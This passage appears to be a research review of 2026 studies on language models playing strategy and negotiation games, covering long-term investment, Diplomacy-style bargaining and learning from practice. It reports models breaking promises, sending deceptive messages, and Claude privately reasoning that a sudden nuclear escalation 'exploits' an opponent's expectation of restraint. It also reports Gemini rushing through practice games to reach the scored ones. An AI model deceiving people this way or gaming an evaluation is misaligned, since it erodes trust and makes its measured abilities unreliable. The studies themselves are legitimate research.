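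GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fairly high profits but put nearly everything into the old battery. In one run, GPT-5 decided to "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for the supercapacitor). A long lead time is a good reason to start research early, so GPT-5 seems to have given too little weight to later gains.

The task description may explain why the models neglected the new technology, a supercapacitor. Nobody told them how the score worked, and the instructions asked only for strategic decisions for the coming year. A manager who cared about eight years' profit could reasonably neglect a product that pays off near the end. Allen and McDonald partly tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than o3-mini had with the original instructions. With the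 new instructions, o3-mini spent so much on the supercapacitor that the simulation often fired it for losing money. The models could shift their spending when told to, but had trouble balancing the two products.

In a further test, the simulation could not fire managers. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and earned little from the new product, so early dismissals did not cause the pattern. The comparison with people is rougher because the students were taking a course on this kind of problem and played unsupervised.

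### Threats the model did not look for

A person playing Civilization VI can see the map, the warnings and the rivals' movements without having to ask, while a model that plays through text receives only the answers to its own queries. Liam Wilkinson, who built a harness with 76 commands for the game, calls this limitation the "sensorium effect" in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). In one of his games, a model built a strong lead in science while France spread its religion across the map for 76 turns. The model had commands for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. In another game, a model was close to a diplomatic victory when it noticed that French culture had been spreading for a hundred turns. It destroyed the city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons, but France still won the game.

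*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in September with 23 full games played by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The models won three. Their written guidance was to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns, and no more often as the end approached.

In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model never checked during those last 20 turns. In the other twelve it did, but by then it may have been too late to catch up, since a player needs cities and production in place before it can respond. The study does not show that more frequent checks would have prevented any of the defeats.

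Missed information can't explain all the weak investment in these games either, because the guidance covered investment. It included a warning that a player with three cities at turn 100 would struggle to catch one with five, and advice against holding more than 500 gold without a plan for it. Andrews and colleagues say the models often ignored such advice.

The models carried out between 48% and 66% of their written plans within ten turns, counting a partly completed plan as half. The plans they dropped included founding a second city and building science districts in new cities. These models had identified the investments as worthwhile but did not make them, as the second view predicts. However, they may have had good reason to drop some plans, and the measure doesn't separate those from plans they neglected. The sample was also small, with 142 plans from 13 games.

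### One plan or six

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, attribute models' neglect of slow investments to divided attention. They used CivRealm, a version of Freeciv for testing AI, where a player has to manage technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and the army, all of which depend on the same production. Earlier harnesses put the whole state of the game into one prompt, which could exceed 15,000 tokens late in the game, and asked for one plan covering everything. According to Jin and colleagues, when an army approaches, the plan then deals mostly with that threat and neglects slow investments such as granaries and marketplaces.

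The SAGA system gives the model a short summary and lets it request details. It then writes a separate plan for each area, so a military emergency can change the army's orders without changing what the cities are building. Every six turns it also sets goals with deadlines, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns. Another part of the system describes in words where nearby cities and enemies are.

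In June 2026, the researchers compared SAGA with five other designs over ten games each, all using the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. After 150 turns, SAGA had 16.3 buildings on average, and no other design had more than 7.5. SAGA also had the highest average score, 60.7, but its lead over the next two designs, which scored 47.8 and 43.7, could have been due to chance.

SAGA also had the strongest army, with an average military rating of 59.3 against 35.9 for the next best. If the other designs had simply spent their building money on military emergencies, one would expect them to have ended up with strong armies instead. They did not, although they may have built and lost more units. SAGA's instructions also included human-written strategic advice, which could have helped with every part of the game.

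Removing one part of SAGA at a time gives clearer evidence:

| Version | Score | Technologies | Buildings | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Without the description of the map | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| Without requests for details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| Without regular goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

Without regular goals, the model abandoned research halfway and switched production before buildings were complete, while its army grew slightly. This is what we would expect from divided attention. Being unable to ask for details hurt its play even more, so access to information mattered at least as much. Jin and colleagues did not test a version that merged the separate plans into one and changed nothing else, so the effect of splitting them is unknown.

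Knowledge of the game also made a large difference. When each design could study its finished games and take advice into the next, the two best competitors improved from 31 and 35 points in their first game to about 80 in their fifth. Both still put everything into one plan, but they ended well above the 57 points SAGA scored in its first game. SAGA rose to 90. These figures come from one series of games per design, and scores varied widely from game to game.

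Liu and colleagues built their own version of SAGA for the small Qwen3-8B model. It scored 13.2 points in their Freeciv games, compared with 7.6 for simple prompting and about 23 for the same model after reinforcement learning.

### Leaving the details to a program

Another way to reduce the load is to take small decisions away from the model. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the Civilization VI study of the same name, did this in Civilization V. The language model chose which kind of victory to pursue, what to research and how much weight to give 34 priorities, such as expansion or gold. The game's built-in program then moved the units and ran the cities.

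Each game had eight players and a single winner, so the researchers needed a better measure than wins. They trained a network to estimate each turn how likely every player was to win the game, based on facts such as population, technologies and influence. The in-game score predicted victories by conquest well but other kinds poorly, so a player can lead on points while someone else is about to win.

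Across 307 games in early 2026, none of the seven language models consistently beat the built-in program's own choice of strategy. The best roughly matched it, which is respectable, since people had been improving that program for more than a decade. But the models made only the strategic decisions, so the work of managing individual units can't explain why they didn't do better.

The models also tended to change the kind of victory they were pursuing only when their estimated chance of winning was already below one in eight, an equal share for eight players. Changing late is a disadvantage in such a game because investments made for the old aim may be of little use for the new one.

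Chen and colleagues also replaced the detailed reports with short briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy. If too much detail were the main problem, most models should have improved. On a rating scale that sets the built-in program at 1500, Kimi K2.5 gained 67 points and Qwen 3.5 gained 75, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99. A weaker model wrote the briefings, so they may have left out facts that Sonnet would have used. Sonnet played only 28 games in each condition, so its figure is less certain.

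### Separating the causes

These studies differ in their games, models and harnesses, so comparing their results can't settle how much each cause contributes. A better test would change one thing at a time from the same position. The Freeciv software that Liu and colleagues released makes this possible, because it can reload a saved game and play it on from there as often as needed. Researchers could give a model the same position in several forms:

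- as it normally appears
- with every relevant fact about rivals and cities already listed
- with only the production decisions to make, while a program handles everything else
- with the average final score that followed each option in replays

If the model invested sooner when given the list of facts, missed information had caused the delay. If it improved when it had only production to manage, that would indicate divided attention. If it invested sooner only after seeing the replayed results, it had been misjudging the value of investments. If it still delayed after seeing those results, its problem was with carrying out plans, not choosing them.

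This test would be especially useful on the newest models. GPT-6 Astra judged Freeciv positions for Liu and colleagues but did not play the game. The Civilization VI games used older models such as GPT-5.4, and the newest models to play Back Bay Battery dated from late 2025. GPT-6 Astra's record on Vending-Bench 2 provides little evidence about early investment, because a single vending machine offers few ways to reinvest the profits.

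## Can models bargain well over many turns?

In a long game, players often make deals in which they give up something now, such as territory or a share of a scarce resource, for help several turns later. Language models write fluent offers, promises and threats, but researchers disagree about whether these messages serve a long-term plan.

Two explanations for weak bargaining come up repeatedly. One is *agreeableness*. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and pleasant, which may lead a model to accept a poor offer when it should hold out. The other is *lost commitments*, where the model loses track of what it and the other players have promised, so its moves stop matching its words. We would expect an agreeable model to give away too much but keep its promises, while a model that loses track of them would break deals even when it gains nothing.

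### Diplomacy and Cicero

The best-known test of bargaining over many turns is the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so an attack on a defended place fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to another player. Before moving, the players talk in private and then write secret orders, which all take effect at once.

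No promise in Diplomacy is binding. France might ask Germany to support an attack on Belgium. If Germany agrees but sends its army into France instead, France finds out only when the orders take effect. Germany may gain a supply centre, but it then has to find its next ally among players who saw what it did.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022 by using a planning program to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write messages that fit those moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. Meta's Diplodocus, also from 2022, played a version of Diplomacy without messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually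 avoid. However, one professional player saw some skill in Cicero's negotiating, because it had learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase.

Cicero shows that fluent messages can advance a long-term plan when a separate program makes the plan. A general-purpose model has to make the plan and write the messages itself.

### General-purpose models at Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets an ordinary chatbot model play the full game of Diplomacy. It lists the legal orders, describes each unit's surroundings, and stores a private diary and a rating of every rival, from enemy to ally. In the main test, the evaluated model always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation at a time. Games began in 1901 on the game's calendar and ended by 1925. The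 score was the sum of the years France survived, its supply centres and a bonus for an early win.

OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2 and Kimi-K2 40.6, while the small Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

The researchers also had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. When messages were allowed, the other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these friendships made o3 reluctant to take territory from allies, which would fit agreeableness. The evidence is only suggestive, because they did not test whether the two leads really differ, and both scores with messages had margins of error of more than three points.

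Talking with other players may also have hurt the performance of o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,280 planning puzzles, three board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and Diplomacy. o1 solved 59% of the puzzles and drew 70% of its tic-tac-toe games against a solver, but drew none at Connect Four or chess. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with hints, o1 averaged 16.4 points out of 25 with two players and 14.2 with five. The researchers report that interaction with many players could make o1's otherwise strong reasoning less coherent, which would be a problem of keeping track rather than of being too agreeable.

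Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models playing France kept their promises, using GPT-4o to find each promise and compare it with the next orders. These are the shares of promises that the models broke:

| Model | Not to interfere | To defend or not attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
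| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, since the models kept the promises that required little of them and broke those that would have tied up their units. But some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the study counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas support requires a correctly written order, and the models often got support orders wrong.

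The models were also too passive. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. A prompt that urged it to attack cut this to 24%, and a similar prompt raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. The models evidently had some skill that they used only when prompted to attack.

Human players who talk more tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from online games, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gains in supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics throughout the game. Success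 may partly explain the extra talking, because a player who is doing well has more to offer and more people who want to talk. Models given the same positions used a different mix of tactics from people, and further training on human messages brought them closer, though sounding more like a human player won't necessarily help a model win more games.

### Playing against people

Diplomacy demands so much tactical skill that it can hide how well a player bargains, so *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game based on the conquest game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. They see only their own territories and the neighbouring ones. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. No agreement is binding. Players can also send troops to help a rival.

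The April 2026 study covers more than 1,100 games. In 82 of them, one person played against three models. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions, using six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

| | Humans | Average of the models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
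| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.5% for the humans' deals instead of 83.5%.)

Being agreeable does not by itself make a model lose. The average model accepted more and promised more than the humans, and won about half as often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was even more accommodating on these measures and won as often as the humans did. It resembled them in how many rivals it approached and how readily it attacked players it had negotiated with. It also sent deceptive messages in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the average model. It may also have been better at the rest of the game.

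O'Neill and colleagues next changed the instructions or options of one player at a time, while its opponents played as before:

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiate with one partner only | 16.7% |
| Demand better terms | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from others | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

A player who could not negotiate won far less often, so talk clearly mattered in this game. But the silent player was at a special disadvantage because its three rivals could still make deals with one another. The drop for a single partner could be due to chance.

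The last three rows are good evidence that the models could bargain harder than they normally did. When told to demand better terms, they accepted 51.5% of offers outright, down from 68.5%, and closed just as many deals. The gain in wins depended on facing opponents who bargained less hard. Each game has only one winner, so four players given the same instruction could not all have won more often.

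In one game, a model used talk to advance a plan over many turns. Playing Yellow, it hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, formed alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, restored their alliance on turn 14 and used Blue's troops. Yellow then betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won.

### Accepting a losing deal

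When two players haggle over a single price, it is easy to tell who gave away too much. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 and a seller will take at least $60, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price between the two benefits both. At $90, the seller gets $30 of the $40 they can gain together, or 75%. If the seller's minimum were $110, every price would be a loss for at least one of them, so they should not make a deal.

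In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 such negotiations of up to ten rounds between five models. The prompt told each model never to accept a losing deal, and they rarely did. When a good deal was possible, each model accepted a losing one less than 1% of the time. When none was possible, buyers almost always refused, while sellers accepted losing deals at rates ranging from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

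These mistakes were much more common against a tough opponent. When o3 was the buyer and no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Both had been given a limit and an explicit rule to respect it.

Softer bargainers did not close more deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, closed the fewest deals of any buyer (86.4%) and took the smallest share of the gain (24.3%). As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then came down quickly. It closed 95.6% of its deals and kept 77% of the gain. The pattern is less clear for sellers, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did reasonably well in that role.

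Bergemann and colleagues attribute models' poor bargaining to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, but they did not test that claim. To study how further training changes a bargainer, they trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent.

Imitation made the models bargain harder. In 400 negotiations with GPT-4.1 where no good deal existed, the number of sales the 8-billion-parameter model made at a loss fell from 16 to 2. When good deals did exist, its share of the gain as a seller rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model bargained too hard, and the share of negotiations in which it reached a deal as a seller fell from 97% to 49%.

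Reinforcement learning undid most of this. The smaller model went back to 16 losing sales against GPT-4.1, and it made 26 against o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained with. Both models' shares of the gain fell to about where they had started.

The reward explains why. Apart from points for correct formatting and consistent offers, the model received its share of the gain for a profitable deal and zero for either a losing deal or walking away. Training therefore encouraged it to close deals but not to walk away from losing ones. This shows that a badly chosen reward can make a model agree too readily, though not that ordinary chatbot training does the same. Bergemann and colleagues suggest a penalty for losing deals, which they have not yet tried.

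### Two models and a shared stock

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, May 2026) describes an experiment in which two models repeatedly reached a good agreement and then both ended up worse off because of it, which agreeableness can't explain.

Two models buy from a shared stock of resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. Each model can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, both score nothing. A game lasts four rounds.

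The researchers used only problems that every model had solved alone when given all the information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash then played 720 games in pairs. When the two players' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best possible joint score with messages and 18% without. But they found the best allocation in only a third of those rounds, compared with 70% of rounds when their goals were fully compatible. They found it at least once in 82% of games, so the difficulty was in finding it reliably.

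Yao, Zou and Hawkins identify four kinds of failure:

- **Missing history.** When the researchers erased one partner's memory after each round, the GPT-5 mini and Qwen pairs found the best allocation 6 to 8 percentage points less often. The Claude pairs did slightly better.
- **Anchoring.** After a mediocre round that they could have improved on, pairs repeated exactly the same orders 29% of the time.
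- **Equal splits.** In 12.5% of rounds, both models ordered the same amount of a resource. About half of these rounds fell short of the best result, often because the two players needed different things.
- **Lost agreements.** Models settled on quantities in conversation and then ordered something else. A language model acting as judge found an abandoned agreement in 42% of the rounds in which a pair ordered too much.

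One exchange shows how an agreement gets lost. The stock held 10 stone and 10 wood. The first model's best project needed 1 stone and 5 wood, and the second model's needed 5 stone and 1 wood. Each was worth 9 points. The second model suggested 5 stone each. The first pointed out that this would waste stone and proposed a better split, which the second accepted:

| | Stone | Wood |
|---|---|---|
| First model, as agreed | 2 | 8 |
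| Second model, as agreed | 8 | 2 |
| First model, actual order | 2 | 10 |
| Second model, actual order | 8 | 2 |
| Total ordered, from a stock of 10 each | 10 | 12 |

When ordering, the first model recalculated its purchase, found that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and ordered all 10. Both players scored nothing instead of 9 points each. The model's reasoning at this point mentioned that the other player would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed", but omitted the 2 wood. The researchers say, incorrectly, that this reasoning did not mention the agreement.

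In another game, Qwen said it would take 6 of the 10 units of stone, and Claude agreed to take the other 4. In its last message, Qwen said it would take all 10 and wished Claude luck with the remaining stone, although this would leave none. An attempt to cheat would not explain this, since Qwen also lost points if it ordered too much.

The researchers also told both players everything about each other's projects, in games with Qwen and GPT-5 mini. Wasteful equal splits fell from 5% of rounds to 1.7%, so they had happened largely because players didn't know their partner's needs. Abandoned agreements hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. Anchoring doubled, and the pairs found the best allocation about as often as before. These results are the strongest evidence that abandoned agreements are a separate problem, which more information does not solve. However, the study has no human pairs for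 comparison, and two of its three models were small, cheap versions.

### Signals and deception in a nuclear crisis

In a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, language models never made concessions when they were losing, although a model that is agreeable by nature should. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention in public and chose an action in secret, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides acted simultaneously.

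The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but no model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even minimally. The assigned role probably matters. A model told to lead a nuclear power in a crisis may imitate the leaders in histories and novels, whereas a model told to split some wood and stone may act like a polite colleague. Whatever the reason, agreeableness seems to depend on the situation.

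The gaps between words and actions also looked more deliberate than in the resource game. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the conflict became more serious, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. This behaviour matches Claude's private written reasoning, which Payne (2026) quotes in *Shall we play a game?*, a plain summary of the study. Claude wrote that its opponent would "likely expect continued restraint" and that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

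GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four of them. With a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Payne thinks the model was exploiting its reputation for restraint. Alternatively, the model may have played in its usual cautious way until the deadline left it no time to recover. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

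Opponents wrongly predicted from GPT-5.2's past restraint that it would stay restrained. Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted restraint and lost. The harness supplied much of the models' memory, as a record that faded with time but always kept major betrayals. The simulation therefore shows how models use a record of broken promises, but not whether they could keep such a record themselves.

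### Which explanation fits better

Agreeableness looks like the easier fault to correct. A short instruction made models in the conquest game bargain harder, and with a different role, models stopped making concessions altogether. Losing track of commitments is harder to correct, because models still did it when both sides had all the facts. It may also do more harm in a long game, where a player has more promises to remember for longer. But the problem is not universal, since the models in the conquest game kept their agreements at least as often as people did. Those agreements were simpler than a division of several resources, which may be why the models kept them.

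A harness might help with lost commitments by storing each agreement and showing it to the model again just before the model acts. Yao, Zou and Hawkins recommend this kind of support but did not test it.

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The Diplomacy studies used o1, o3 and their contemporaries, the price negotiations used models from 2025, and none of the studies included the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation. Even some late-2026 work uses old models. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, October 2026) describes a trade negotiation game in which every language model player ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

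Their design is still useful because it tracks what happens after a deal is signed. Six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade once a year for five years, and the game then calculates what is actually delivered. A country may secure a large share of a product and find that the exporter can't produce enough. A plainly prompted model got agreement on 75% of its proposals, but its final economic score was only 57.1. A system that also kept records of past deals, modelled its opponents and learned from how deals turned out scored 68.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their table only partly supports this, because the five kinds of player they compared rank in the same order on both measures.

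Another October 2026 study, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, points to a more basic difficulty. It tested how well models could predict how a Diplomacy board would change if one player gave different orders. Models trained on the game did much better when they could also see the other players' orders, but models that were only prompted showed no comparable gain. Players talk in Diplomacy mainly to find out what the others will do, so a model that can't use this information even when it is complete and true will gain little from a conversation, however well it bargains.

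*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026) reports that models played repeated games more stably when they could exchange one non-binding message of eight or nine words per round. Stable play is not necessarily profitable, since two players can settle into a poor arrangement, as the pairs that kept repeating their orders did.

Some results cover the newest models. The ten-game comparison of November 2026 included a bargaining game, but its ratings compare models only with one another. The top models' good prices on Vending-Bench 2 are limited evidence of bargaining skill, because suppliers want to sell and so are easier to bargain with than a rival trying to win. The trading game SidConArena is closer to bargaining with a rival, but its June 2026 results predate GPT-6 Astra.

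## Do models improve with practice at an unfamiliar game?

The chess and Connect Four results suggest that models play best at games that people have written a lot about. If a model's skill came only from what people have written, it should play an unfamiliar game badly and not improve. A model might instead build up skill by playing, as a person does. The evidence was against this for most of 2026 and began to change only in the autumn.

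### What a model can carry from one game to the next

When AlphaZero practised chess, each batch of games changed the numbers inside its network, called its weights. A finished language model's weights stay the same however many games it plays, so a lesson from one game can reach the next only as text. *S3Gym* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites Reflexion as an example of learning through text. In Reflexion, a model comments on its earlier attempts and uses the comments in later ones.

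In a long series of games, this text consists of the notes the model chooses to write and the summaries that compaction produces. To improve, the model has to notice what mattered, write it down in a usable form and act on it when a similar position comes up. A note such as "manage resources carefully" can remain after every compaction and still have no effect on the model's moves.

Updating a model's weights through practice works very well if there is time for enough games. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a program that taught itself the card game Slay the Spire on a desktop computer in about a month. After about 13.8 million practice games, it won 90 of 100 games with one character at a very high difficulty. Besides practice, it had the advantage of searching up to 262,000 positions before each move. The language models in the studies below had between 8 and 128 games, so they had to learn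 far more from each one.

### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a little-known board game in which the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is suitable for testing learning because models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it is played almost entirely with cards, so a model's weak vision matters little. The test covers the first five in-game days of a campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives.

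The model receives the rules, a card database and a map, and can keep notes. It plays the same five days repeatedly, knowing that only the last fifth of its games will count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results on 1 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below the 20 objectives one experienced player had achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they were already better in their first games. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted its last four chances to practise by ending games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

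The models' main tactical weakness was *fatigue*, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The last column matches the formula 24 / (1 + fatigue), as if a 24-card deck lost one card every round in addition to the fatigue. Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 0.6 would therefore almost double the time available for objectives. An expert first deals with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue, while the models often went straight for an objective and lost rounds as a result. They were still playing this shortsightedly after 30 games.

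The models also experimented too little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the best possible deck might allow twice the score of the worst. The main choices give 32 types of deck. A model with 24 practice games could have tried most of them once, but each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games, and one never used any other. Newer models did not experiment more, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

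Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. If poor notes had been the only problem, this should have solved it. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which fits the second view. But this result was less firm than it looked, because scores rose by more when Epoch later wrote a better guide that recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow. So the models could follow specific instructions but had trouble turning general advice into moves, though the more specific guide also left them much less to plan.

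### Human players and a banned card

The July comparison relied on one expert's account of a recent game. Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI collected better evidence by paying 15 people to play up to ten games each, through a text interface much like the one the models use. Two dropped out. The rest had varying experience of the game, and all came from the benchmark makers' contacts, so their average is only a rough guide to how well people in general would do. The highest human score so far is 21, the maximum.

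GPT-6 Astra soon matched it. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, dated 7 October, the model reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let the model avoid most of the difficulties of fatigue and travel. The best human player had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without discovering how strong it could be.

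Epoch AI considered this a legitimate way to play but banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so the ban probably did not make older scores unfair.

Finding such a card is a sign of good play, but not necessarily of learning from practice. The models can look up cards, so Astra could have seen its potential by reading the text. Astra's perfect scores overturned the July finding that models play the game far worse than experts, but they don't show whether models improve with practice.

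### Measuring learning separately from skill

To answer that, Epoch AI calculates a *learning score*. A model normally plays ten games, of which the last two count, and its result is the better of those two. The same model also makes a separate run of only two games, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. Then

learning score = (best of the last two games out of ten) − (best of two games without practice).

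A model that achieves 15 objectives in every game has a high result but a learning score of zero. Both halves of the formula take the better of two games, so a lucky game is equally likely to raise either half. In the summer of 2026, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game as a test in July 2026 but suspected that the setup was one reason the models didn't learn more. The models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes where they needed long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more games.

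Epoch declined most of these suggestions because it considers keeping useful notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It had also tried runs of 18 games and found that the extra practice made little difference. A similar disagreement arose over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The auditors' concern was reasonable, because Epoch's own tests show that memory settings can matter as much as practice. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction came at 250,000 tokens than when it came near the end of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference amounts to between two and three objectives.

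Newer models learned more under similar conditions. By October, most other leading models with positive scores were gaining two or three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one experimental setting, which Epoch does not specify. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* then reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced Neon's release on 18 November, so Ou's finding dates from late November or the first days of December 2026.

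The comparison with people may be a little unfair to the models. A person can't start again without any memory of the game, so Epoch measures improvement by subtracting each person's result in the first two games from their result in the last two. The participants knew that their early games would not count, which may have lowered those scores and made their improvement look larger, though Epoch saw no sign that anyone played those games carelessly. The models were trying to score as high as possible in the games used as their starting point.

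These results count against the simplest form of the third view, in which models play badly only because they haven't practised. The July models had 24 practice games, a place for notes and, in one test, expert advice, and they still played badly. Practice had begun to help by the autumn, when notes and compaction were still the only ways to carry lessons forward, so the newer models were evidently better at using them. This may be a result of training, which would fit the third view, but the benchmark doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

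Other work suggests that this ability is improving quickly. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which follows agents through very long runs on practical tasks, reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of leading models. However, its tasks are not games, and an agent that improves within one long task does not have to carry lessons over to a new start. A single game in ARC-AGI-3 also gives a model time to learn, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes in these games were more precise and denser with information than those of other models.

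### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Another way to separate knowledge from skill is to compare a famous game with a newer one of the same kind. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) did this in October with a benchmark called SpireClimb. The original Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, and models know a lot about it. The sequel, which AgenticSTS also used, came out in 2026, so the models' training data should contain much less about it.

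Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6.1 Sol did best at the original's hardest setting, winning 20% of its games. Apart from Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the models won almost none.

| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra's wins | Top human players' wins (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, base difficulty | 98% | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | 95% |

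Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win at all. The gap between 98% and 17% for the same model also shows how much results depend on the difficulty setting. At the base setting, a player can probably win despite some poor card choices, but at the hardest setting the same choices may lose the game many battles later.

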